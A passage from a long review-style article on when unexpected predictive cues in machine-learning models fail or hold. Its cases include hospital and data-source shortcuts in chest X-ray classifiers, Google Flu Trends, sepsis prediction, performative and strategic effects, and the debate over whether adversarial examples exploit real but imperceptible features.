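The method does not identify the cue the models relied on, but a doctor could look for it by starting with how the selected X-rays differ from the full set. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for a miscellaneous group of conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. The proportions by sex and race also differed significantly.

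### Averages and groups

The results of Nastl and Hardt and those of OODSelect are compatible, because a cue can help on average and still harm a minority. Suppose that in a new domain the unexpected cue from the worked example keeps its validity of 0.6 for 80% of people but reverses to −0.6 for the other 20%, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Its validity over the whole domain is then 0.36. The policy that uses both cues has an achievement of 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the policy that uses only the expected cue, so someone who compared averages would keep the unexpected cue. For the 20%, however, the policy that uses both cues has an achievement of −0.14, while the other policy still has an achievement of 0.50.

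Nastl and Hardt's results are therefore a good reason not to discard a cue just because it is non-causal or unexplained, but they do not show that any particular cue is reliable for every group of people within a domain. To check that, a designer would have to compare the model's accuracy with and without the cue in each group that matters. If the groups can be identified in advance, the designer may be able to keep the cue for the 80% and ignore it for the rest. The subsets that OODSelect finds are less useful here, because the method needs each case's true label to select it, and a hospital does not have that label when a new patient arrives.

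Checking the groups also requires true outcomes from each one. Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy in a new environment without true outcomes, for example from the model's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that they fail on datasets whose subgroups are defined by a strong spurious correlation. But they ranked performance fairly well on an image dataset divided by type of object, which involves no such correlation, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These methods are therefore least reliable for the groups in which a spurious cue is most likely to have failed.

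## Documented cases of unexpected cues that failed or held

Case studies can identify the cue behind a loss of accuracy, which large comparisons seldom do, because researchers study a single model to work out what it relies on, why that cue predicted the outcome and whether it still did so elsewhere. In some of the best-known cases, the cue was an accident of data collection. In others, it seems to have carried information that experts had overlooked.

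### A pneumonia model that recognized hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The unexpected cue was the hospital each X-ray came from. Technicians put a metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and the markers often differed between hospitals.

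Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted the metal marker, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital, so the researchers concluded that the network did not need the marker. Painting over it would probably have changed little. They suspect that subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images made the hospital identifiable.

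The hospital predicted the diagnosis because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. In the combined test set, about 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the others did. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone had an AUC (the chance of ranking a patient with pneumonia above one without it) of 0.861. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates was real, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

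The pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. This drop exaggerates how much worse the network became, because recognizing the hospital had inflated the first figure. When Zech and colleagues tested it on each original hospital separately, which removed that advantage, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. In Indiana, the network told apart patients from the same hospital about as well as it ever had.

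An experiment settled the matter. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
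| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, recognizing the hospital did not help the network, and its AUC was almost the same in Indiana. As the rates moved apart, its AUC rose on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but did not improve in Indiana. The Indiana AUC even fell slightly, which suggests that relying on the hospital made the network worse at reading X-rays, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label and the intervals are wide.

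The problem would have remained even if the model had been used in only one hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

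In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier not to use a related cue, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. It predicted better at other hospitals than a classifier with ordinary training, as one would expect if the cue was spurious.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognized the data source

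In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that the networks relied on left-right markers, the position of the patient's shoulders and the edges of the picture, and sometimes also on the lungs.

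The researchers found these cues with heatmaps and with a generative network trained to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed markers and changed the borders of the image. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite diagnosis, so the network must have changed most of the features they relied on.

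The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to disease, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested the networks on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain, and also trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. The researchers had expected the Spanish dataset to contain fewer shortcuts because all its images came from a single region, but its negative images came from one hospital and its positive ones from several, in different years.

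To confirm that the networks used the markers, the researchers exchanged the markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The probability for the positive image fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so the marker was far from the only cue. They also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. Simpler networks lost just as much accuracy in the new dataset, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

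Even the lower figures may overstate how much the networks learned about lungs. Patient position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognize a patient's sex about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If men and women had different rates of infection, a network could gain accuracy everywhere without learning anything about lungs. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave describes a model that infers that a patient is elderly and so more likely to have the disease. He calls such a shortcut "not wrong per se". By the definitions used here, age may well be a robust cue. But a doctor who already knows the patient's age and expects the model's output to be based on the lungs may count age twice.

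These failures occurred in tests. According to the Allen School, at least one of the models, COVID-Net, was deployed in several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

Later work looked for shortcuts in the datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from the others in a dataset, the property is a possible shortcut there. Both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The result for those three datasets is encouraging, but it covers only the properties tested.

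### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the 45 that followed those figures most closely, regardless of what the searches meant.

The terms were known from the start, but a later study by researchers at Google and the CDC showed what kind of cues they were. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) sorted them by topic. Terms for complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the search volume. Related diseases such as strep throat made up 16%, and antibiotics and cold remedies 12% each. Symptoms of flu itself made up only 8%. These terms predicted flu because the illnesses they refer to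 tend to be common in the same months as flu.

Before launch, the developers tested the model on a flu season they had left out of the fitting. It did about as well on that season as on the others, which they took as a sign that they had not overfitted. But all the seasons in the data were ordinary winter ones. In spring 2009, a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic, and the correlation between the model's estimates and the official figures fell from 0.906 to 0.290 in the first wave.

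In the second wave, that autumn, the correlation recovered to 0.916, but the typical error was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 before the pandemic. The model followed the rise and fall of the illness but greatly underestimated the amount. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found a much stronger relation in the first wave than Cook and colleagues did, perhaps because they analysed different weeks. They agreed that the level was wrong, and estimated that the model registered only 3% of the extra illness in the official figures.

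Cook and colleagues looked for the cause by building models from single search terms. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures during the pandemic, but searches for symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were too low to match them. This is good evidence that the cues least directly connected with flu failed. It does not show why people searched for them less, though Cook and colleagues suggest the season and the nature of the new illness as possible reasons.

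Google replaced the model in September 2009 with a version that used about 160 terms. Searches about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the volume, so the cues made far more sense, but the model still went wrong. In the peak week of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of visits, when the official figure was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues calculate that it overestimated the season's extra illness by a factor of 2.68, although its weekly estimates still accounted for 90% of the variation in the official figures. Monitoring only the correlation would have missed this error.

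The table shows how much of the weekly variation in the official figures each version accounted for:

| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, later use | Updated model, fitting period | Updated model, later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 64% | 94% | 73% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 79% | 27% | 77% | 57% |
| New York | 89% | 3% | 51% | 77% |

The New York figures are hard to interpret because the original model's estimates for the whole state were compared with illness in the city. Still, they show that a cue can hold reasonably well for a country and fail in one part of it.

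Later researchers disagreed about whether the searches were worth using. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, found that repeating the most recent weekly figure forecast flu more accurately than Google Flu Trends. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, combined Google's estimates with the official figures from the previous three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the provisional figures that the CDC publishes before all its reports are in.

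These findings are compatible because the searches still carried information about flu, even though the fixed formula for converting them into visits had gone out of date. The cue was worth keeping, but only with recent outcomes to correct it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 without giving a reason.

### Tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade breast cancer using three features of the cancer cells, and these features have changed little since the 1920s. Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, found that the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells, also helps predict which patients will survive.

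Beck and colleagues' program, C-Path, took 6,642 measurements of each tissue image. The researchers did not choose the predictive features in advance. A regression that sets most weights to zero selected the ones that best predicted five-year survival. They trained the model on data from 248 patients of the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then refitted it on many resampled versions of the data to find out which features mattered reliably. Eleven features had weights whose 95% intervals excluded zero, and three of these described the stroma.

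Because there were far more measurements than patients, some features were bound to predict survival by chance. Earlier studies gave some reason to trust the stromal features, since they had linked the stroma's molecular properties and scar-like areas within it to the course of the disease. The more important test was on 286 patients from Vancouver General Hospital, who tended to be older and to have more advanced cancer. The model's score was also associated with survival in this group (P = 0.001), and remained so after controlling for age, tumour size, grade and several other factors.

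In the published patient counts, 85% of the Dutch patients the model classified as low-risk were still alive and under observation after five years, compared with 69% of those it classified as high-risk. In Vancouver, the figures were 78% and 62%, so the gap was about 16 percentage points in both places. These percentages are not survival rates, because they don't separate patients who died from those who dropped out of observation. The comparison is therefore rough, but it gives no sign that the score became less useful in Vancouver.

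The confirmation has a weakness. C-Path has to find the stroma before it can measure it, and Beck and colleagues had trained the part that does this on images from both hospitals, though they excluded the Vancouver patients involved from the test. When they retrained this part on Dutch images alone, the score no longer had a significant association with survival in Vancouver. They suggest that the program needed more varied images to recognize stroma accurately. If so, the relation between stroma and survival held in Vancouver, but training on Dutch images alone did not prepare the program to recognize stroma there. A hospital that wanted to use C-Path would have needed the relation to hold among its patients and the program to recognize stroma in its images.

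Later work supports the general finding better than it supports the particular features. In *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis*, Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2023) built a new score using data from patients in a large American study. The score's most influential tissue feature was the density of fibroblasts, a type of cell found in the stroma. The third most influential was variation in how the stroma takes up stain, which resembles one of the features C-Path had selected, the variability of the stroma's texture.

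Amgad and colleagues also tried leaving out the cues from the stroma. In the patients they used to develop the score, the high-risk group died from breast cancer at 6.59 times the rate of the low-risk group. With a version of the score based only on the cancer cells and standard laboratory markers, the ratio was 3.97. In a separate group of patients with more advanced cancer, the two versions did about equally well. The full score predicted deaths from breast cancer in one independent group (P < 0.001), but its association with overall survival in the advanced-cancer group was not quite significant (P = 0.055). The stroma therefore seems to be a real cue whose usefulness varies between groups of patients.

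### Knee pain and chess

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but the grade explains little of the variation in patients' pain. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reported pain instead of the doctors' grade. Black patients in their data reported more pain than white patients. The standard grade accounted for 9% of this difference and the network's score for 43%, which suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grading system misses.

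The test patients were not in the training data but came from the same research project, so this confirmation is weaker than the one in Vancouver. The result also concerns the network's overall score, not a named feature that doctors could look for.

A later study using knee X-rays from the same project gives reason for caution. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. Knees are very unlikely to reveal either habit directly, so the networks probably picked up traces of the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's background. The same traces could be related to pain, though this does not show that the pain network used them. Testing that network on X-rays from other clinics and machines would be a better check.

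Chess allows a different kind of confirmation, because the rules never change and a program can be tested by playing. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without using human ideas about the game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that may go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters saw positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

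This is good evidence that experts can learn what the program uses, which is rare for an unanticipated cue. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are useful to people. Four players are a small sample, some of the improvement could have come from practice with difficult positions, and solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is easier than recognizing when it applies in a game. AlphaZero can also calculate much further ahead than a person can, so a concept that is reliable for the program might be less useful to someone who cannot calculate that far.

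### Patients' race in X-rays

Some cues remain detectable across hospitals, but researchers still disagree about whether a model should use them. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Radiologists know of no way to see race in an X-ray, yet the networks predicted it with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body mass index, disease patterns and breast density were each poor predictors of race on their own. The networks still worked when the researchers filtered out much of the detail in the images.

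It remains uncertain why neural networks can predict a patient's race from chest X-rays. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings for taking and processing the images affected these predictions in two widely used datasets, partly because the hospitals had X-rayed patients of different races differently. When Lotter adjusted a diagnostic model for these technical differences, without using any information about race, the gap between groups in how often it missed disease narrowed. Some of the cue may therefore come from how patients were X-rayed rather than from their bodies, though Lotter does not claim that the settings explain all of it.

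A network can represent a cue without using it, so none of this shows that a diagnostic model relies on race. Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues (2024) studied diagnostic models for X-rays, skin images and eye images in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Models that encoded demographic information more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups, which is consistent with the models using that information as a shortcut. The researchers could correct these differences in the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest in new hospitals. Models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer there.

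The networks' ability to recognize race transferred very well to new hospitals, but the fairness of models that encoded race did not. Testing that ability at a new hospital would be misleading, because a diagnosis relies on race and disease being related in the same way there. That relation depends on which patients come to the hospital and how doctors label their images. Even if it were stable, a model that missed more disease in one group would be objectionable because it would harm those patients.

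### What best separated the failures from the successes

Testing on an independent population was the method that most often showed correctly whether a cue could be trusted. It revealed the failures of the pneumonia and COVID-19 models and supported the cues in breast tissue. It also revealed the failure in Laubrock's 2026 experiment, where a language model that had learned to recognize AI-written news mistook human chat messages for AI-written ones and vice versa.

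Testing on independent data is not enough if the new population shares the conditions that made the cue work. Google's held-out flu season was another ordinary winter. The Spanish X-rays came from another country, but patient position differed between the positive and negative images there too. Good average performance can also hide groups of patients for whom a cue fails, as the OODSelect search suggested for chest X-rays.

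Knowing why a cue worked did not distinguish the cues that failed from those that held. It is clear why the hospital predicted pneumonia and why people with flu search for its symptoms, but nobody has given a comparable account of what the knee network detects. A known mechanism is more useful for choosing the next test. Once Zech and colleagues knew that the cue depended on different rates of pneumonia, they could predict that it would be useless within a single hospital or at a hospital absent from the training data. The same reasoning applies to marks left by treatment, such as a chest tube that reveals a collapsed lung after doctors have found it. Such a cue may work at every hospital and still be no help with a patient who has not yet been treated.

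Removing the suspected artefact gave the most specific evidence. When Zech and colleagues made the rates of pneumonia equal at the two original hospitals, the AUC there was 0.739, very close to the 0.732 they later measured in Indiana. An analyst without access to Indiana could have forecast that result well from the balanced test, whereas a forecast from the ordinary test would have been far too optimistic. This is only one case, and the interval for Indiana runs from 0.645 to 0.819. The method also requires somebody to suspect the right artefact. It could not be used on the first COVID-19 dataset, because each source contained only one diagnosis and the rates could not be made equal.

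The best order is therefore to work out what could have created the cue, test the model with that influence removed, and then test it on a new population where the influence differs. Of these cases, only the pneumonia study came close to including all three steps.

### Why the cases give no rates

About half of the unexpected cues in these cases failed, but that is not a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate, because researchers had a reason to publish each case. A model that looks excellent and then fails makes a striking paper, and so does a cue that experts had missed for decades. A model that uses an odd cue and loses two points of accuracy at the next hospital is less likely to attract attention. Even Zech and colleagues found a significant loss in only three of their five comparisons between hospitals, although the small number of pneumonia cases in Indiana may have hidden others.

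Studies that simply report accuracy at a new site often find smaller losses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025, including these four:

| Task | Original site | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Telling COVID-19, flu and normal lungs apart in CT scans (2022) | AUC 0.91 | AUC 0.90 |
| Finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans (2024) | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.933 |
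| Finding serious prostate cancer in MRI scans (2025) | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.91 |
| Classifying bone metastases in CT scans (2025) | 92.3% accuracy | 91.1% accuracy |

The brain-scan model performed this well only because its developers had added artificial images to the training data. Without those images, its AUC at the new site was 0.836. The COVID-19 task was similar to that of the X-ray detectors, but in contrast to their results, performance barely dropped.

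These studies do not identify the cues their models used, so the small losses could mean that the models relied on signs of disease or on shortcuts that also worked at the new sites. The six studies also do not cover a random sample of medical models, because their authors had access to a second site and chose to report the result.

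## Cues that decisions, users or attackers can alter

Testing a model at a second hospital shows whether its cues still work given existing differences between hospitals, such as their machines and patients. A cue can pass every such test and still fail later because doctors act on the model's output, people adapt to the policy, or an attacker alters the input.

### When a decision removes a cue's validity

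*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was for doctors to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics (Caruana, 2017, *Transparent ML*). One method learned readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

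This pattern was real. Hospitals usually put asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked. The doctors on the project suggested that people with asthma also benefit from watching their breathing and seeking help sooner, according to the talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but the data could not show exactly how dangerous it would be to send these patients home, because doing so would have removed the intensive care but not the early arrival.

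Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients and used logistic regression instead. The networks had learned from the same data, so they could have picked up the asthma pattern, and others like it, without anyone noticing.

The models predicted the risk of death under patients' usual care, but the decision depended on the risk if a patient went home. Suppose that 15% of asthmatic patients would die at home, 5% would die with intensive care, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on past records gives asthmatic patients a risk of 5%, lower than that of other patients, so the hospital sends them home and 15% die. A retrained model gives them a risk of 15%, so the hospital returns them to intensive care and 5% die. Each model is correct for the period it was trained on but wrong for the next. Training on equal numbers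 of asthmatic patients from both periods gives a risk of 10%, which is wrong for both.

This is an example of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A policy is performatively stable if it is still the best one for the data that its own use produces. No single risk estimate for asthmatic patients is stable, because a low estimate sends them home, where many die, and a high estimate sends them to intensive care, where few do. The hospital would need separate estimates of the risk at home and the risk in intensive care. If asthmatic patients never went home, the hospital cannot estimate the risk at home from past records, and it should not send patients home to find out, so it has to rely on medical knowledge.

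The asthma cue would have been acceptable for another purpose, such as forecasting how many patients will die under existing care. Whether it is robust therefore depends on how the hospital uses the prediction, even if the patients and the model stay the same.

### Cues that arrive after the decision

A model can also rely on traces of decisions people have already made. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sells a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early treatment of sepsis is associated with fewer deaths. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this model on about 77,000 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis.

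Kamran and colleagues found that the model had an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all its predictions before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Some of those predictions came after clinicians had recognized the illness. When the researchers excluded them, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Becker's Hospital Review reports 53% accuracy for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture (a test for infection). That appears to be a different cut-off.

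Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The fall in AUC fits this explanation but does not prove it, because patients are also likely to be visibly sicker by the time a doctor recognizes sepsis. Deleting clinicians' orders from the model's input but keeping patients' vital signs would test this more directly. Epic replied that other organizations had studied the model in different clinical workflows and reported benefits to patients.

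An order for a blood culture can be a valid cue at every hospital and still give no new information to the doctor who placed it. The same is true of a chest tube as a cue for a collapsed lung. If doctors began to wait for the alert before ordering tests, the blood culture order would also come later or not at all.

The choice of criterion can make this problem worse. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met that definition. A model could therefore predict the formal onset several hours ahead and still be too late to help.

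### A retailer changes its discounts

In the next case, the operator changed a cue through a decision unrelated to the model. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that wanted to predict churn, which it defined as a new customer making no second purchase within a year. The model used 368 features of each customer's first 30 days.

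The retailer built the model in September 2013. Since churn takes a year to observe, the training data covered only customers who first bought something between January and September 2012. The retailer launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October 2012, and no earlier discount had exceeded 20%. It used the model on customers who arrived between October 2013 and February 2014.

The AUC of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and that of a model built from decision trees fell from 0.736 to 0.686. Both lost a little over a fifth of their advantage over guessing. Duan and colleagues then trained a second model on the later customers and compared how the two used each feature. Before the promotion, customers who had received large discounts by email were more likely to leave. Afterwards, they were less likely to. (The paper's introduction describes the reversed cue as the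 number of promotional emails, but its analysis shows the size of the largest emailed discount.)

The promotion is a plausible cause, but more than a year separated the two groups of customers, and other things may have changed too. Discounts labeled "large" were also at most 20% in the training data but could be far higher later, so the model was partly extrapolating beyond the values it was trained on.

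The company could have anticipated trouble before seeing any outcomes, because it had launched the promotion 11 months before it built the model, and the model relied on discounts. Listing the cues it controlled would have been enough for the company to suspect a problem.

### People who adapt to the policy

The retailer and Google Flu Trends both relied on cues that depended on what people chose to do, but nobody was trying to mislead them. When a policy decides who gets a loan, a job or a university place, people have a reason to change the cues it uses. Research on strategic classification treats this as a game in which the operator chooses a rule, people learn it and alter their features if doing so leaves them better off, and the operator then applies the rule to the altered features. The operator should therefore choose the rule that works best after people have responded, which may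 not be the one that best fits the training data.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants would repay a loan. The lender's model finds two cues, finishing a free online budgeting course and paying rent on time for two years. In the training data, each cue is present for 80% of the applicants who repay and 20% of those who don't. Each cue therefore has a validity of 0.60, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

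The lender now announces that it will approve anyone who has one particular cue. A loan is worth $500 to every applicant. Acquiring the cue does not change whether someone repays. The table shows what happens for different costs, including two possible costs for the rent record:

| Cue | Cost to those who would repay | Cost to those who would not | Have the cue afterwards (repay / do not repay) | Validity afterwards |
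|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeting course | $20 | $20 | 100% / 100% | None |
| Rent record | $600 | $600 | 80% / 20% | 0.60 |
| Rent record | $300 | $900 | 100% / 20% | 0.82 |

Everyone takes the course, so taking it no longer distinguishes applicants. The rent record remains as predictive as before if it costs more than the loan is worth, and becomes more predictive if only applicants who would repay can afford it. But if the loan were worth $1,000, everyone would acquire the rent record at any of these prices, making it as useless as the course. A cue that works in a small trial may therefore fail when the same policy is used to allocate something more valuable.

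An unanticipated cue has some protection at first, because applicants don't know about it either. That protection weakens as applicants compare results or the lender explains its decisions. Data from a second lender would not reveal the problem if its applicants had no reason to take the course.

Causation matters more here than in the comparisons of natural shifts. Suppose the course teaches people to manage money, and half of the newcomers to it who would have defaulted now repay. Before the announcement, 40% of all applicants lacked the course and would have defaulted, so the share who repay rises from 50% to 70%. The course still has no validity as a cue, since everyone has taken it, but the lender and many applicants are better off. If the course is instead only a sign that people were already careful, the lender approves everyone and half default.

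### Predictive features that people cannot see

Like a loan applicant, an attacker has an incentive to change a cue, but may be able to do so with almost no effort. Adversarial examples are inputs, often pictures, that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these inputs often exploit features that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Many researchers had previously regarded adversarial examples as errors unrelated to anything useful.

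"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" considers a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and calls a feature useful if its standardized value, multiplied by the label, is positive on average. When the classes are equally common, this average is the feature's correlation with the label, and so its cue validity. A useful feature is "non-robust" if the worst small change to each picture can reduce that average to zero or below. "Fragile" is a clearer word for these features, because the paper's term concerns tiny deliberate changes, not changes of environment.

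A cue can remain reliable under large accidental changes but fail under a much smaller deliberate one. Suppose two classes of picture differ only in a faint scattered pattern. In one class, half of the 10,000 pixels are 0.01 brighter than average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half are 0.01 darker. In the other class, the pattern is reversed. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3 hides the difference in any single pixel, but a rule that adds up the evidence from all the pixels is right more than 99.9% of the time. Adding as much random noise again only lowers this to about 99%, and dimming the whole picture has no effect. But an attacker who knows the pattern can make the rule wrong more than 99.9% of the time by shifting each pixel 0.02 toward the other class's pattern, which is about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

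To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten categories.
2. They gave each training picture a new target category, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the next category on the list.
3. They altered each picture slightly until the classifier put it in the target category. To a person, it looked the same as before.
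4. They labelled the altered picture with the target category and trained a new classifier on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, every picture of a dog carries the label "frog". A classifier that learned what dogs look like would therefore call the dogs in the test frogs, and score close to zero. These are the accuracies on the ordinary test pictures:

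| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new classifiers were trained only on pictures whose labels a person would reject, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny alterations carried information that also predicts the categories of unaltered pictures.

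### Objections to the experiment

The alterations might have contained faint traces of visible features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a simple classifier that could use only features that small changes cannot reverse. When trained on the random-target pictures, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so some of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. When trained on the fixed-rule pictures, it scored 6.81%, below chance. The 43.7% from the fixed-rule pictures is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%.

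In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. He briefly trained a network to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these scored 49.7%. Wallace concluded that the labels leak information about the first network, and that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this.

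Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the comparison in *Discussion and Author Responses* but denied that it weakened their argument. If a first network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often have green backgrounds, a second network trained on that mistake can learn that green suggests frogs. This helps on the test only because green does predict frogs. Likewise, a network could learn something useful from the altered pictures only if the alterations used features that also help classify ordinary pictures. This reply is convincing for the fixed-rule pictures, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

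Some adversarial examples do not use such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made alterations that fooled one network but not a group of similar ones. Under one limit on their size, they fooled a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned from what the pictures showed and learned nothing useful from the alterations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

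### Patterns, noise and artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that this debate had left out the possibility that a fragile feature is an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. The other possibilities are that the feature is noise or that it is a real pattern in the world that people cannot perceive, much as some birds see colours in feathers that most people cannot.

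Artefacts can be informative. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes, which might mislead someone into thinking the horn itself had changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure the speed of approaching storms. Buckner's other example comes from adding up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump. The sum overshoots near the jump, however many waves one adds. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is a poor guide to its height. In a heart recording, it could help an analyst time the beats but cause a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

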